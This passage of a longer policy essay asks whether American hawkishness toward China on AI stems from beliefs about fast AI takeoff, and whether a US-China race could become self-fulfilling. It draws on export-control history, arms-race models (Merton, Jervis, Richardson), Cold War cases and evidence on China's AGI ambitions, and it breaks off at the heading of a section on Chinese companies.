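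All three men were looking back on a controversial policy, and an official who had been thinking about superintelligence might prefer to emphasize more widely accepted reasons. But the timing partly supports their accounts. The controls came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer itself says key officials became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared.

Takeoff beliefs may have influenced later rules more, such as the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, a framework for controlling chip sales worldwide. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that officials worried AI might lead to profound economic and military breakthroughs, so they wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control over where companies develop and run the most capable systems. That reasoning is closer to the takeoff argument than Estevez's comparison with radar is, though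 a country could want such control over any important military technology.

In the last days of Biden's presidency, Axios reported that every background conversation with his senior officials had come back to China. The officials mentioned ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private they said, in effect, that nothing mattered except keeping China from getting to AI first. Sullivan warned on the record that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed.

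The report is good evidence that beating China was the administration's priority, but much weaker evidence that officials expected a decisive strategic advantage. The remark that nothing else mattered is a paraphrase of anonymous conversations, with no reason given. The same article predicts that the race will have no single winner, because other countries will soon match each big advance through research, hacking or spying. Sullivan also thought Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI.

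The administration was also divided. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one the government was about to ban. The White House and three other agencies rejected the idea. In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand", although she had spent much of the previous two years pressing allies to tighten their own controls.

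The accounts suggest that a small group convinced that compute was important designed the 2022 controls, and that other officials supported the controls for ordinary military reasons. Some of that group may also have expected a fast takeoff, but belief in scaling laws and distrust of China were enough to produce the policy.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The boldest official call for a race came from outside the administration, in the November 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its top recommendation was that Congress set up and pay for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that the United States had to take this extremely seriously.

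In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that the report's 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, all in the sections that recommend building it. Nothing there supports Helberg's claim. The report does show that China wants to lead the world in AI, but a government can want a large and advanced AI industry without trying to build AGI.

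Lovely also found basic mistakes. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a model rather than a company. It defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, but then says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first description roughly matches the usual meaning of AGI and the second is closer to superintelligence, so Congress could not have used this definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

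The mistakes make the commission look careless, but the lack of evidence is more serious. A recommendation to start a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project should come with some analysis of what China is doing. Lovely doesn't rule out that China was pursuing AGI, but he argues that if the commission had good evidence of this, it should have included it.

The episode reveals little about takeoff beliefs. By comparing AGI to the atomic bomb, the commission implied that the first country to build it would gain an exceptional advantage. But if AGI appears only in the recommendations, the report can't contain much argument about how a small lead would grow or what the winner could do with it. Helberg later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration, which defined winning differently than the commission had.

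### Trump's version of the race

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said the model showed that the race was very competitive and that the president had been right to remove rules that hampered American companies. The administration's goal soon became to spread American chips, models and applications around the world. In August 2025 it dropped a ban on selling China two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in exchange for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

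Krishnan's and Sacks's doubts about AGI would justify this change but may not have caused it. Phenomenal World argues that American technology companies had reached the limit of what they could earn under the hardware controls and were looking for growth abroad. Some officials told The Wire China that the chip deals were not a deliberate change of strategy. The government had lost many of the specialists who used to make export policy, including much of the National Security Council, which left decisions to the president. Nvidia's chief executive had also found a way to deal with Trump directly. A former official who served under both Trump and Biden described the atmosphere as "transactional".

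Trump's statements are hard to fit to any theory of takeoff. He has said that whoever wins AI wins, which sounds like the dominance doctrine, but his administration also let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes from such sales that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). By then he had been talking about "super intelligence" for months, but taking the technology seriously had not made him consistently favour either racing or restraint.

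Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a September 2026 paper in which RAND proposes a "Freedom of Action" strategy. Because so much about the next phase of takeoff is unknown, RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. The United States would seek geopolitical advantage over rivals, but also tools for verifying agreements with them. Uncertainty about takeoff can therefore be a reason to prepare for both a race and a treaty.

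### What companies gain from a race

Many of the most outspoken people in this debate have money at stake. Transformer's account draws on *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim about how technology companies have used the idea of a race. Companies were doing this before the current interest in AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was testifying to the Senate because of a scandal over his company's handling of personal data when he said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

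AGI has also been part of the sales talk from early on. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data.

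Military contractors had a more direct interest. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had signed a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Palantir, a data company whose chief executive says America must "dominate" in AI, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion.

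Other companies mainly wanted to avoid regulation. In an essay against safety rules, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. His firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta funded a group whose advertisements warned that America had to protect its edge. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race a crucial asset for American AI companies because it wins them backing from their own government and potentially others.

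This evidence shows that companies profit from the race and promote it. Their interests explain much less about which policies the government chose, because different companies wanted opposite things. The 2022 controls hurt Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the country, and China's share of its revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024. Three American makers of chipmaking equipment also protested, hired a well-known lobbyist and sent a flood of letters to Congress and federal agencies. Neither Nvidia nor the equipment makers could stop the controls, though the equipment makers kept much of their Chinese business. Lobbying better explains the later decisions to sell chips, which followed Jensen Huang's meetings with Trump.

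Financial interest also doesn't prove that a belief is insincere. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after he published *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have written the essay with a fund in mind, or he may have invested in what he already believed. Anthropic's support for chip controls raises the same question. When beliefs and interests favour the same position, it is very hard for outsiders to tell which one explains it.

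### An older rivalry, and a useful argument

American politicians had reasons to oppose Chinese technology long before they worried about takeoff. In 2019 the first Trump administration barred suppliers from selling American technology to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei without a licence. The rule worked badly because companies argued that goods they made abroad were not American exports, so in 2020 the administration extended it to foreign goods that relied on American technology. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Estevez describes the Biden controls as a continuation of this policy.

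Events outside AI also affected the timing of the controls. China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 visit to Taiwan with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were already well under way and were not a response to the exercises, but that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" and made the remaining steps more urgent.

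This rivalry also explains how the race became a cause for both parties. Axios described the need to stay ahead of China in AI as a rare belief that Trump and Biden shared. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race" at a June 2026 event with Brian Mast, and that Bessent had said two days earlier that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. Neither remark depends on a theory of self-improving AI.

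Rivalry alone does not explain why the government targeted AI chips in 2022. Buchanan recalls that few people in Washington cared much about AI that year because they were preoccupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The rivalry provided political support, but the choice of target came from a small group of specialists who already believed that compute would determine who led in AI.

People also invoke China to win support for other goals. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was no real secret in Washington that people can get almost anything done if they "attach the word China" to it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that talk of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice domestic regulation. Supporters of safety rules use such language too. In his farewell address, Biden called for safeguards on AI and insisted in the same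 passage that America, not China, must lead its development.

In a passage that the triple-risk paper quotes, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance. The lobbying record is strong evidence that they promoted it. Whether they also constructed it depends on what China is doing, which we can't determine from what American companies say.

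Public statements about China and AI are a poor guide to what people believe about takeoff, because people may choose an argument for its usefulness. A lobbyist who cares mainly about contracts may talk about superintelligence, and an official who cares mainly about language models may talk about nuclear weapons, as Chhabra says happened in 2022.

### Measuring the link

These accounts of hawkish views rely on essays, interviews, testimony and reporting. None includes a survey of a representative group of researchers or officials on both how fast they expect takeoff to be and what America should do about China. The accounts can show that belief in a fast takeoff is neither necessary nor sufficient for hawkish views, but they do not measure how much more common those views are among people who hold that belief.

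In a 2018 survey experiment for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. Before answering, some respondents read a message about staying ahead of China, some about the risks of an arms race, and some an appeal to common humanity. On average, respondents weakly supported both policies. The message about risks reduced support for military investment, while the others made little difference.

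The result suggests that many Americans did not see competing and cooperating as alternatives, and that a short message about staying ahead did little to make them more hawkish. It is not direct evidence about takeoff, because none of the messages described AI that improves itself or a winner that gains lasting dominance. It also predates ChatGPT, and officials who have read *Situational Awareness* may react differently from the public.

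Counting how often witnesses at congressional hearings mention AGI and China together would be easy, but it would mostly show which arguments people find useful. A confidential survey of officials and AI researchers would be better, especially if some of them first read evidence that takeoff may be starting, such as METR's findings about Anthropic. The survey would need to ask whether they expect people to keep control of superintelligence. Otherwise it would put Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky in the same group, and if expecting takeoff leads some people to favor racing and others to favor a ban, the two effects could cancel out.

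## What a self-fulfilling arms race is, and what history shows

American beliefs about China could also affect what China does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. Hawks would then have helped to create the danger they feared. This charge is serious but hard to prove, because in hindsight almost any rivalry can look like two sides reacting to each other.

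### Merton's definition

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) explains it with the story of a sound bank that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everyone at once. Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause one.

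Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. An arms race is therefore self-fulfilling if it exists because one side wrongly believed the other was racing and acted on that belief. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) adds that at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think the belief was true from the start. Merton called this a "reign of error", because whoever made the prediction can point to the outcome as proof.

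Biggs tests for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. For an arms race, this means asking whether the rival would have held back if the first country had not thought it was racing. Two other situations can look like a self-fulfilling arms race.

| | Was the rival racing at first? | Did it race later? | Would it have raced anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
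| Self-fulfilling race | No | Yes | No |
| Correct forecast | Yes, or about to | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided race | No | No | No |

A security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure, can arise even when both sides correctly understand what the other is doing. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that a state that is certain of its neighbour's good intentions today cannot be certain of them in ten years. Both countries might therefore arm as insurance, each understanding why the other is doing so. A self-fulfilling race is usually a security dilemma that began with a mistaken belief about what the other side was doing.

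Merton also mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents itself from coming true. For example, a warning that a rival is about to take the lead may prompt measures that keep the rival behind. The warning then looks mistaken, even if the rival would have taken the lead without those measures.

Banking history is a reason to be careful with these stories. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American bank failures in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, which found that the banks that failed were already weaker than the survivors. Runs could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed one. Many of the rumours later blamed for bank collapses may have been roughly true.

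### Why governments act on weak evidence

One of two reasons Biggs gives for why people act on false beliefs, both especially relevant to arms races, is that one mistake can do much more harm than the other. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses a little time, while one who leaves it in a failing bank loses everything. Governments that believe in a decisive strategic advantage see a similar imbalance. Suppose that racing against a country that is not racing does 1 unit of harm, and that holding back against one that is racing does 20. A government should then race if it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that its rival is racing. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that racing will make the rival race too, which is how the mistake becomes self-fulfilling.

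The other reason is that somebody may gain from spreading the belief. A politician can provoke another country and then present its reaction as unprovoked aggression. Biggs notes that people who spread a false belief need not be lying, and that the most convincing advocates sincerely believe what they say. So American companies that warn about China could help start a self-fulfilling race even if they are sincere.

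### The spiral and deterrence models

Racing can provoke a rival or restrain it, depending on the rival. In a 1976 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways governments misjudge which will happen. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, hoping it will behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first government decides that it was too mild and adds more punishment, until a minor disagreement has grown into a confrontation. This happens partly because governments underestimate how threatening they look. They think circumstances forced them to act, and they assume the rival knows this, so they see its reaction as malice.

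In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to a rival, hoping it will behave better. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first government decides to stand firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far, which can start a war. Firmness is therefore the right policy under the deterrence model, and conciliation under the spiral model.

Firmness is safest against a rival that knows it wants more than it admits. Concessions are also riskier if the rival is strong, if its demands are illegitimate, or if its gains would help it take more later. The last condition matters for AI because, if takeoff hawks are right that a lead can grow during takeoff, giving up a lead is one of the most dangerous concessions a country could make. But the same belief would also make an American lead more frightening to China, so firmness would be more likely to provoke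 China.

A rival arms under both models, so it is hard to tell from its arming which one applies. Jervis writes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If behaviour alone could settle the question, governments in a spiral would notice and try to get out of it. He recommends looking in the archives. If the spiral model applied, leaders' private papers should show that they feared attack, regretted the contest and would have welcomed mutual limits. If the deterrence model applied, the papers should show that leaders planned to expand and treated concessions as opportunities to exploit.

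Without archives, an observer can check whether the rival's programme began before the supposed provocation, in which case the provocation cannot have caused it. The observer can also check whether the rival slows down when the other side shows restraint. But even a rival that only wants to be safe may not slow down. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma. For example, two countries that each feel secure only with the larger army cannot both be secure, whatever they promise each other. Two governments would be in much the same position if both believed that whoever built superintelligence first would rule the world.

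### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations about the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has two:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and d*x*/d*t* and d*y*/d*t* are the rates at which those levels change. The first country builds faster the more arms its rival has, and *a* measures how strongly it reacts. The burden of its own arms slows it down, and *m* measures this "fatigue". The constant *g* is its "grievance", the hostility or ambition that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The constants *b*, *n* and *h* measure the same things for the second country.

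Suppose *m* and *n* are both 1, the first country has a grievance of 1, and the second has none. The second country would never arm if left alone. Both levels stop changing when *x* = *ay* + 1 and *y* = *bx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 − *ab*) and *y* = *b*/(1 − *ab*).

| Strength of reaction (*a* = *b*) | First country's arms | Second country's arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
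| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

When the countries react strongly to each other's arms, the second ends up with nearly as many arms as the first, although it has no hostility of its own. If the first country's grievance is a mistaken fear of the second, the result is a self-fulfilling race. An official in the first country could see the second's arsenal of 4.74 and conclude that the fear was justified.

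Merton thought a self-fulfilling prophecy would stop only when people gave up the original belief, and he warned that they rarely do so just because someone tells them the truth. In Richardson's model, even giving it up may not be enough. If *g* falls to zero, both arsenals soon start halving about every 1.4 units of time when *a* and *b* are 0.5, and about every 7 units when they are 0.9. If *a* and *b* are above 1, the race continues even after the original mistake is corrected, because each country now has a real arsenal to fear.

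Blame is also hard to assign in this model. Suppose instead that the second country ignores its rival (*b* = 0) but has a grievance of 4.74. If *a* is 0.9 and *g* is 1, the arsenals settle at the same levels as before, 5.26 and 4.74. The two cases differ only if the first country drops its grievance. In the self-fulfilling race, both arsenals then shrink to nothing. Against the hostile rival, the first country's arsenal falls to 4.26 while the second's stays at 4.74, so the first country now has the smaller arsenal.

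### What the statistics show

Richardson tested his model on military spending by the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending had grown exponentially, which he took as support for the model. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that the same growth could come from domestic pressures in each country, such as those from a military-industrial complex, or from a shared fear of some third country.

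Later researchers estimated the equations by checking whether one country's spending rises after the other's does. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of a stable relationship. The evidence is stronger for India and Pakistan, whose military spending fitted an action-reaction pattern fairly well between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

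These results do not show that countries ignore one another. A government may respond years later, with a different kind of weapon, or to what it expects its rival to build, and annual budgets capture these responses poorly. The estimates also depend on the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the form of the equation. Smith warns that researchers have enough freedom to keep searching until they confirm what they already believed. He does give one clear example of a government that reacted to its rivals by a fixed rule. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two combined.

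*Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (Kroenig, 2022) describes a widespread expectation that the United States, Russia and China may enter a three-way nuclear race. In Richardson's model, three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them would be stable. If each country reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6 and fatigue is 1, any two of them would settle down. With all three, each country's reactions add up to 1.2, which is more than fatigue, so the race has no limit.

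Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". To find out whether leaders did stop to think, one has to look at particular cases.

Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, argue that mistaken fears about other countries' technology have led the United States to rush into building weapons it did not necessarily need. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that fits a country's situation badly. Such a build-up is wasteful whether or not the rival responds, so their claim is easier to establish than the claim that a race was self-fulfilling. Of the four cases below, only the missile gap comes close to meeting Merton's definition. The cases show how demanding that definition is, although four famous cases are not a representative sample.

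### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build a bomb were refugees from Nazi rule, and they believed Germany might be ahead.

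At first the fear was reasonable. The German army started a uranium project in 1939 with some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small. That same year the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. American leaders did not learn how little Germany had done until late 1944, when an intelligence mission found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

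From 1942 the belief in a serious German rival was false, and the United States acted on it at enormous expense. But the belief never came true, because the Germans did not speed up. This was mainly because they did not know what the Americans were doing. Some captured German physicists at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima. Secrecy kept the race one-sided, but it can't do the same when people talk publicly about an AI race.

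The project did help start a race with the Soviet Union. Soviet spies reported on British and American work, and Stalin approved a small programme during the war. After Hiroshima he made it an urgent priority, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Soviet response can be traced to the American project with some confidence, but that response did not make the original belief about Germany true. Stalin might also have sought a bomb even if the Americans had never built one.

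### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, American officials debated whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against it. Some members hoped that American restraint would set an example. Supporters of the bomb believed the Soviet Union would build one whatever America did. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work would go ahead.

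The supporters were right about Soviet intentions. Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since about 1946, and Andrei Sakharov, who became one of its main designers, joined the work in 1948. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Sakharov judged in his memoirs that nothing could have persuaded Stalin to give up the hydrogen bomb. He thought Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have exploited it as soon as he could. Sakharov later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, so he had little reason to flatter American hawks. He was a young physicist while Stalin was in power and had no direct knowledge of Stalin's thinking, but Jervis reaches a similar conclusion from Soviet documents.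 Stalin saw rivals as mortal threats and needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Jervis finds it hard to imagine any reasonable American effort that would have persuaded him to do without nuclear weapons.

The American decision may still have affected the pace of the Soviet programme. Within weeks of Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered faster work on the hydrogen bomb. But the programme was already under way, so the belief behind Truman's decision was a correct forecast.

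This does not prove that Truman had to hurry. Herbert York, who had directed one of America's nuclear weapons laboratories, later argued that the United States could safely have waited because it had a large lead in ordinary atomic bombs and could have built a hydrogen bomb soon after a Soviet test. On this view, restraint would not have stopped Stalin, but trying it would have carried little risk. A takeoff hawk could answer that waiting was safe only because a few years' lead in hydrogen bombs was not decisive.

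### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap".

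The missile gap was in America's favour. According to Obsolete, new intelligence showed by 1961 that the Soviet Union had just four ICBMs, while the United States had dozens. Khrushchev had been bluffing, so convincingly that it backfired.

The United States expanded its forces anyway. Kennedy sped up missile production soon after he took office, and his administration's plans led to 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles in submarines. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead America was. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union greatly increased its production of long-range missiles. It overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970 and had about 1,500 by 1972. The American total had stayed at 1,054 since 1967.

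So Americans acted on a false belief that the Soviet Union had more ICBMs, and the belief later became true. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came to think that acting on it had helped make it true. In a 1967 speech he said that American planners had built more than they needed because they were unsure of Soviet plans, and that the Soviet Union was reacting to what they had built.

It is less clear whether the false belief caused the Soviet build-up. McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and satellite photographs confirmed this in September. Most of the American expansion came after officials knew there was no gap, and much of it had other causes, such as pressure from Congress and the air force. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to build missiles. It had developed the ICBM first and faced American bombers that could already reach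 its cities, so it was very unlikely to stop at four missiles.

The later Soviet build-up fits the spiral model even less well. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites work from the 1970s in which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed that America was driving the race. Wohlstetter showed that American officials overestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1950s but mostly underestimated them in the 1960s. The Soviet Union kept adding ICBMs for years after the United States stopped. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official who defends American nuclear policy, but the missile counts support this part of his argument.

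Jervis offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. He thinks that after the mid-1960s both sides had "nightmares of inferiority", which the political influence of their armed forces made worse, and that neither sought superiority in order to coerce the other. Soviet leaders who remembered the Cuban crisis could have kept building out of fear long after the American total levelled off. The missile gap probably made the Soviet build-up faster and larger than it would otherwise have been, but the two countries would have competed without it.

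### Biological weapons after 1972

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty that banned the weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization founded in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, preparing anthrax, smallpox and plague for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

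Many of those involved believed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he believed this until he visited American sites in 1991 and found that their weapons programme had ended long before. Some historians suspect that American intelligence encouraged the mistake by feeding Moscow false reports about secret weapons work through double agents.

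How much this belief explains is uncertain. Biggs would ask whether Soviet leaders would have acted differently if they had known the truth, and they might not have. Ambitious Soviet biologists had promoted the military uses of genetic engineering, which brought money to a neglected field, and the armed forces wanted the weapons. The supposed American programme may have been an excuse for officials who wanted to go ahead anyway.

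In either case, the prophecy was not self-fulfilling. This was another one-sided race, in which only the Soviet Union raced. The United States learned the scale of the Soviet programme only when defectors began describing it in 1989, and it never restarted its own programme. It pressed Moscow to stop, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed.

The case is also evidence against relying on restraint alone. The United States gave up a whole class of weapons, and the Soviet Union either did not believe it or did not care. America lost little militarily, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The treaty had no inspections, so American officials could not discover that the Soviet Union was cheating, and Soviet officials who suspected the Americans had no good way to find out that they were wrong.

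## Whether China is racing, and whether American policy has made it race

American fears of a Chinese AI race could be self-fulfilling only if China was not racing at first, began to race later, and did so because of what the United States said or did. People disagree about all three conditions, partly because they use "racing" for different activities.

Chinese companies are plainly chasing the frontier, in that they are trying to match the best American models. Several also say they are seeking AGI, which a company can do without expecting to get there first. Beyond this, takeoff hawks fear a Chinese government that hurries to build superintelligence before America in order to dominate the world. The dispute is mostly about whether the government is doing that.

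### What Beijing says it wants

China's most comprehensive plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". If the government expected AGI to decide who dominates the world, it would presumably have given AGI more attention in these plans.

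The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, because it can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo first used it in the spring of 2023. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, said the term meant systems that can do many tasks rather than one, and that these were at an early stage. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a sceptic, treats this article as an official clarification. According to the newsletter High Capacity, Xi called AI a strategic technology but did not mention AGI when he led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

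The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, gives a different interpretation of the same record. It notes that China's 2017 AI plan already listed theories of general AI among its research targets. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with a person's core cognitive abilities. Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai later started their own AGI programmes. At the Politburo session where Xi did not mention AGI, he told members to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

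The Beijing institute is good evidence, because it is a state-backed attempt to build AGI in the full sense and is older than both ChatGPT and the American chip controls. But the article also counts large models and AI agents as steps towards AGI, which makes almost any plan to use them part of an AGI strategy. It even credits the AI+ Initiative with setting a national benchmark for "applied AGI". The Jamestown Foundation argues more persuasively that Beijing does not have to choose between spreading AI and advancing it. A plan full of applications therefore does not show that Chinese leaders are indifferent to frontier AI.

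Chinese statements since June 2026 have stressed openness and safety. In July Xi gave his first keynote speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how he promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and promoted a new 29-country organization for cooperation on AI. State media then repeated his line that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI, for example in August in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). Kristy Loke, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, thinks that by building its strategy on openness, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

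A speech to foreign guests is weak evidence for this, since a government that was racing would have good reason to sound relaxed. Officials' statements to Chinese audiences are better evidence, and they are similar. In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning agency compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *A vision for AI development* (2026), a *Beijing Review* article for foreign readers, drew the same comparison in September. Electricity is one of Scott Alexander's examples of technologies that were not races.

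### Money and chips

Spending is harder to fake than speeches, and a state-led race to superintelligence along American lines would require enormous computing clusters. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralize compute. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate notes that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024. Those chips could have filled several clusters of 100,000, the size American companies were building, but they went into many smaller data centres that were often partly idle. One ministry's funding round included AGI, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, but its projects aimed for data centres with only 1,024 chips.

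Chinese investments in AI are also much smaller than American ones. In early 2025 Alibaba said it would invest $52.4 billion in computing infrastructure over three years, the largest such commitment by a private Chinese company. That is $17.5 billion a year, a third of what Google alone spent on capital investment in 2024. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The money was to cover robotics, new materials and drones as well as models. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend about $100 billion a year on Stargate, their data-centre project.

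These comparisons overstate Chinese indifference, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Scattered chips are also weaker evidence of indifference now than they were in 2024. By 2026 the leading Chinese companies were training their best models largely on Nvidia chips in other countries, according to Graylin, a technology executive who interviewed people in the industry. Beijing could not easily pool chips in a Southeast Asian data centre.

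A government might also seek AGI without giant clusters if it thought large language models were the wrong route. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, believes AGI has to interact with the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, finds that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring this approach, with AI that learns from its surroundings and starts out with values set by the Communist Party. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* argues that China is pursuing several routes at once, so it would be better placed than the West if language models turned out to be the wrong one.

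China's modest spending on language models does not prove that it lacks ambition. But takeoff hawks fear a feedback loop that runs mainly on software and could finish in months. Robots that have to learn from real objects would probably improve more slowly, and American companies are not waiting to see whether that approach works.

### What Chinese companies want

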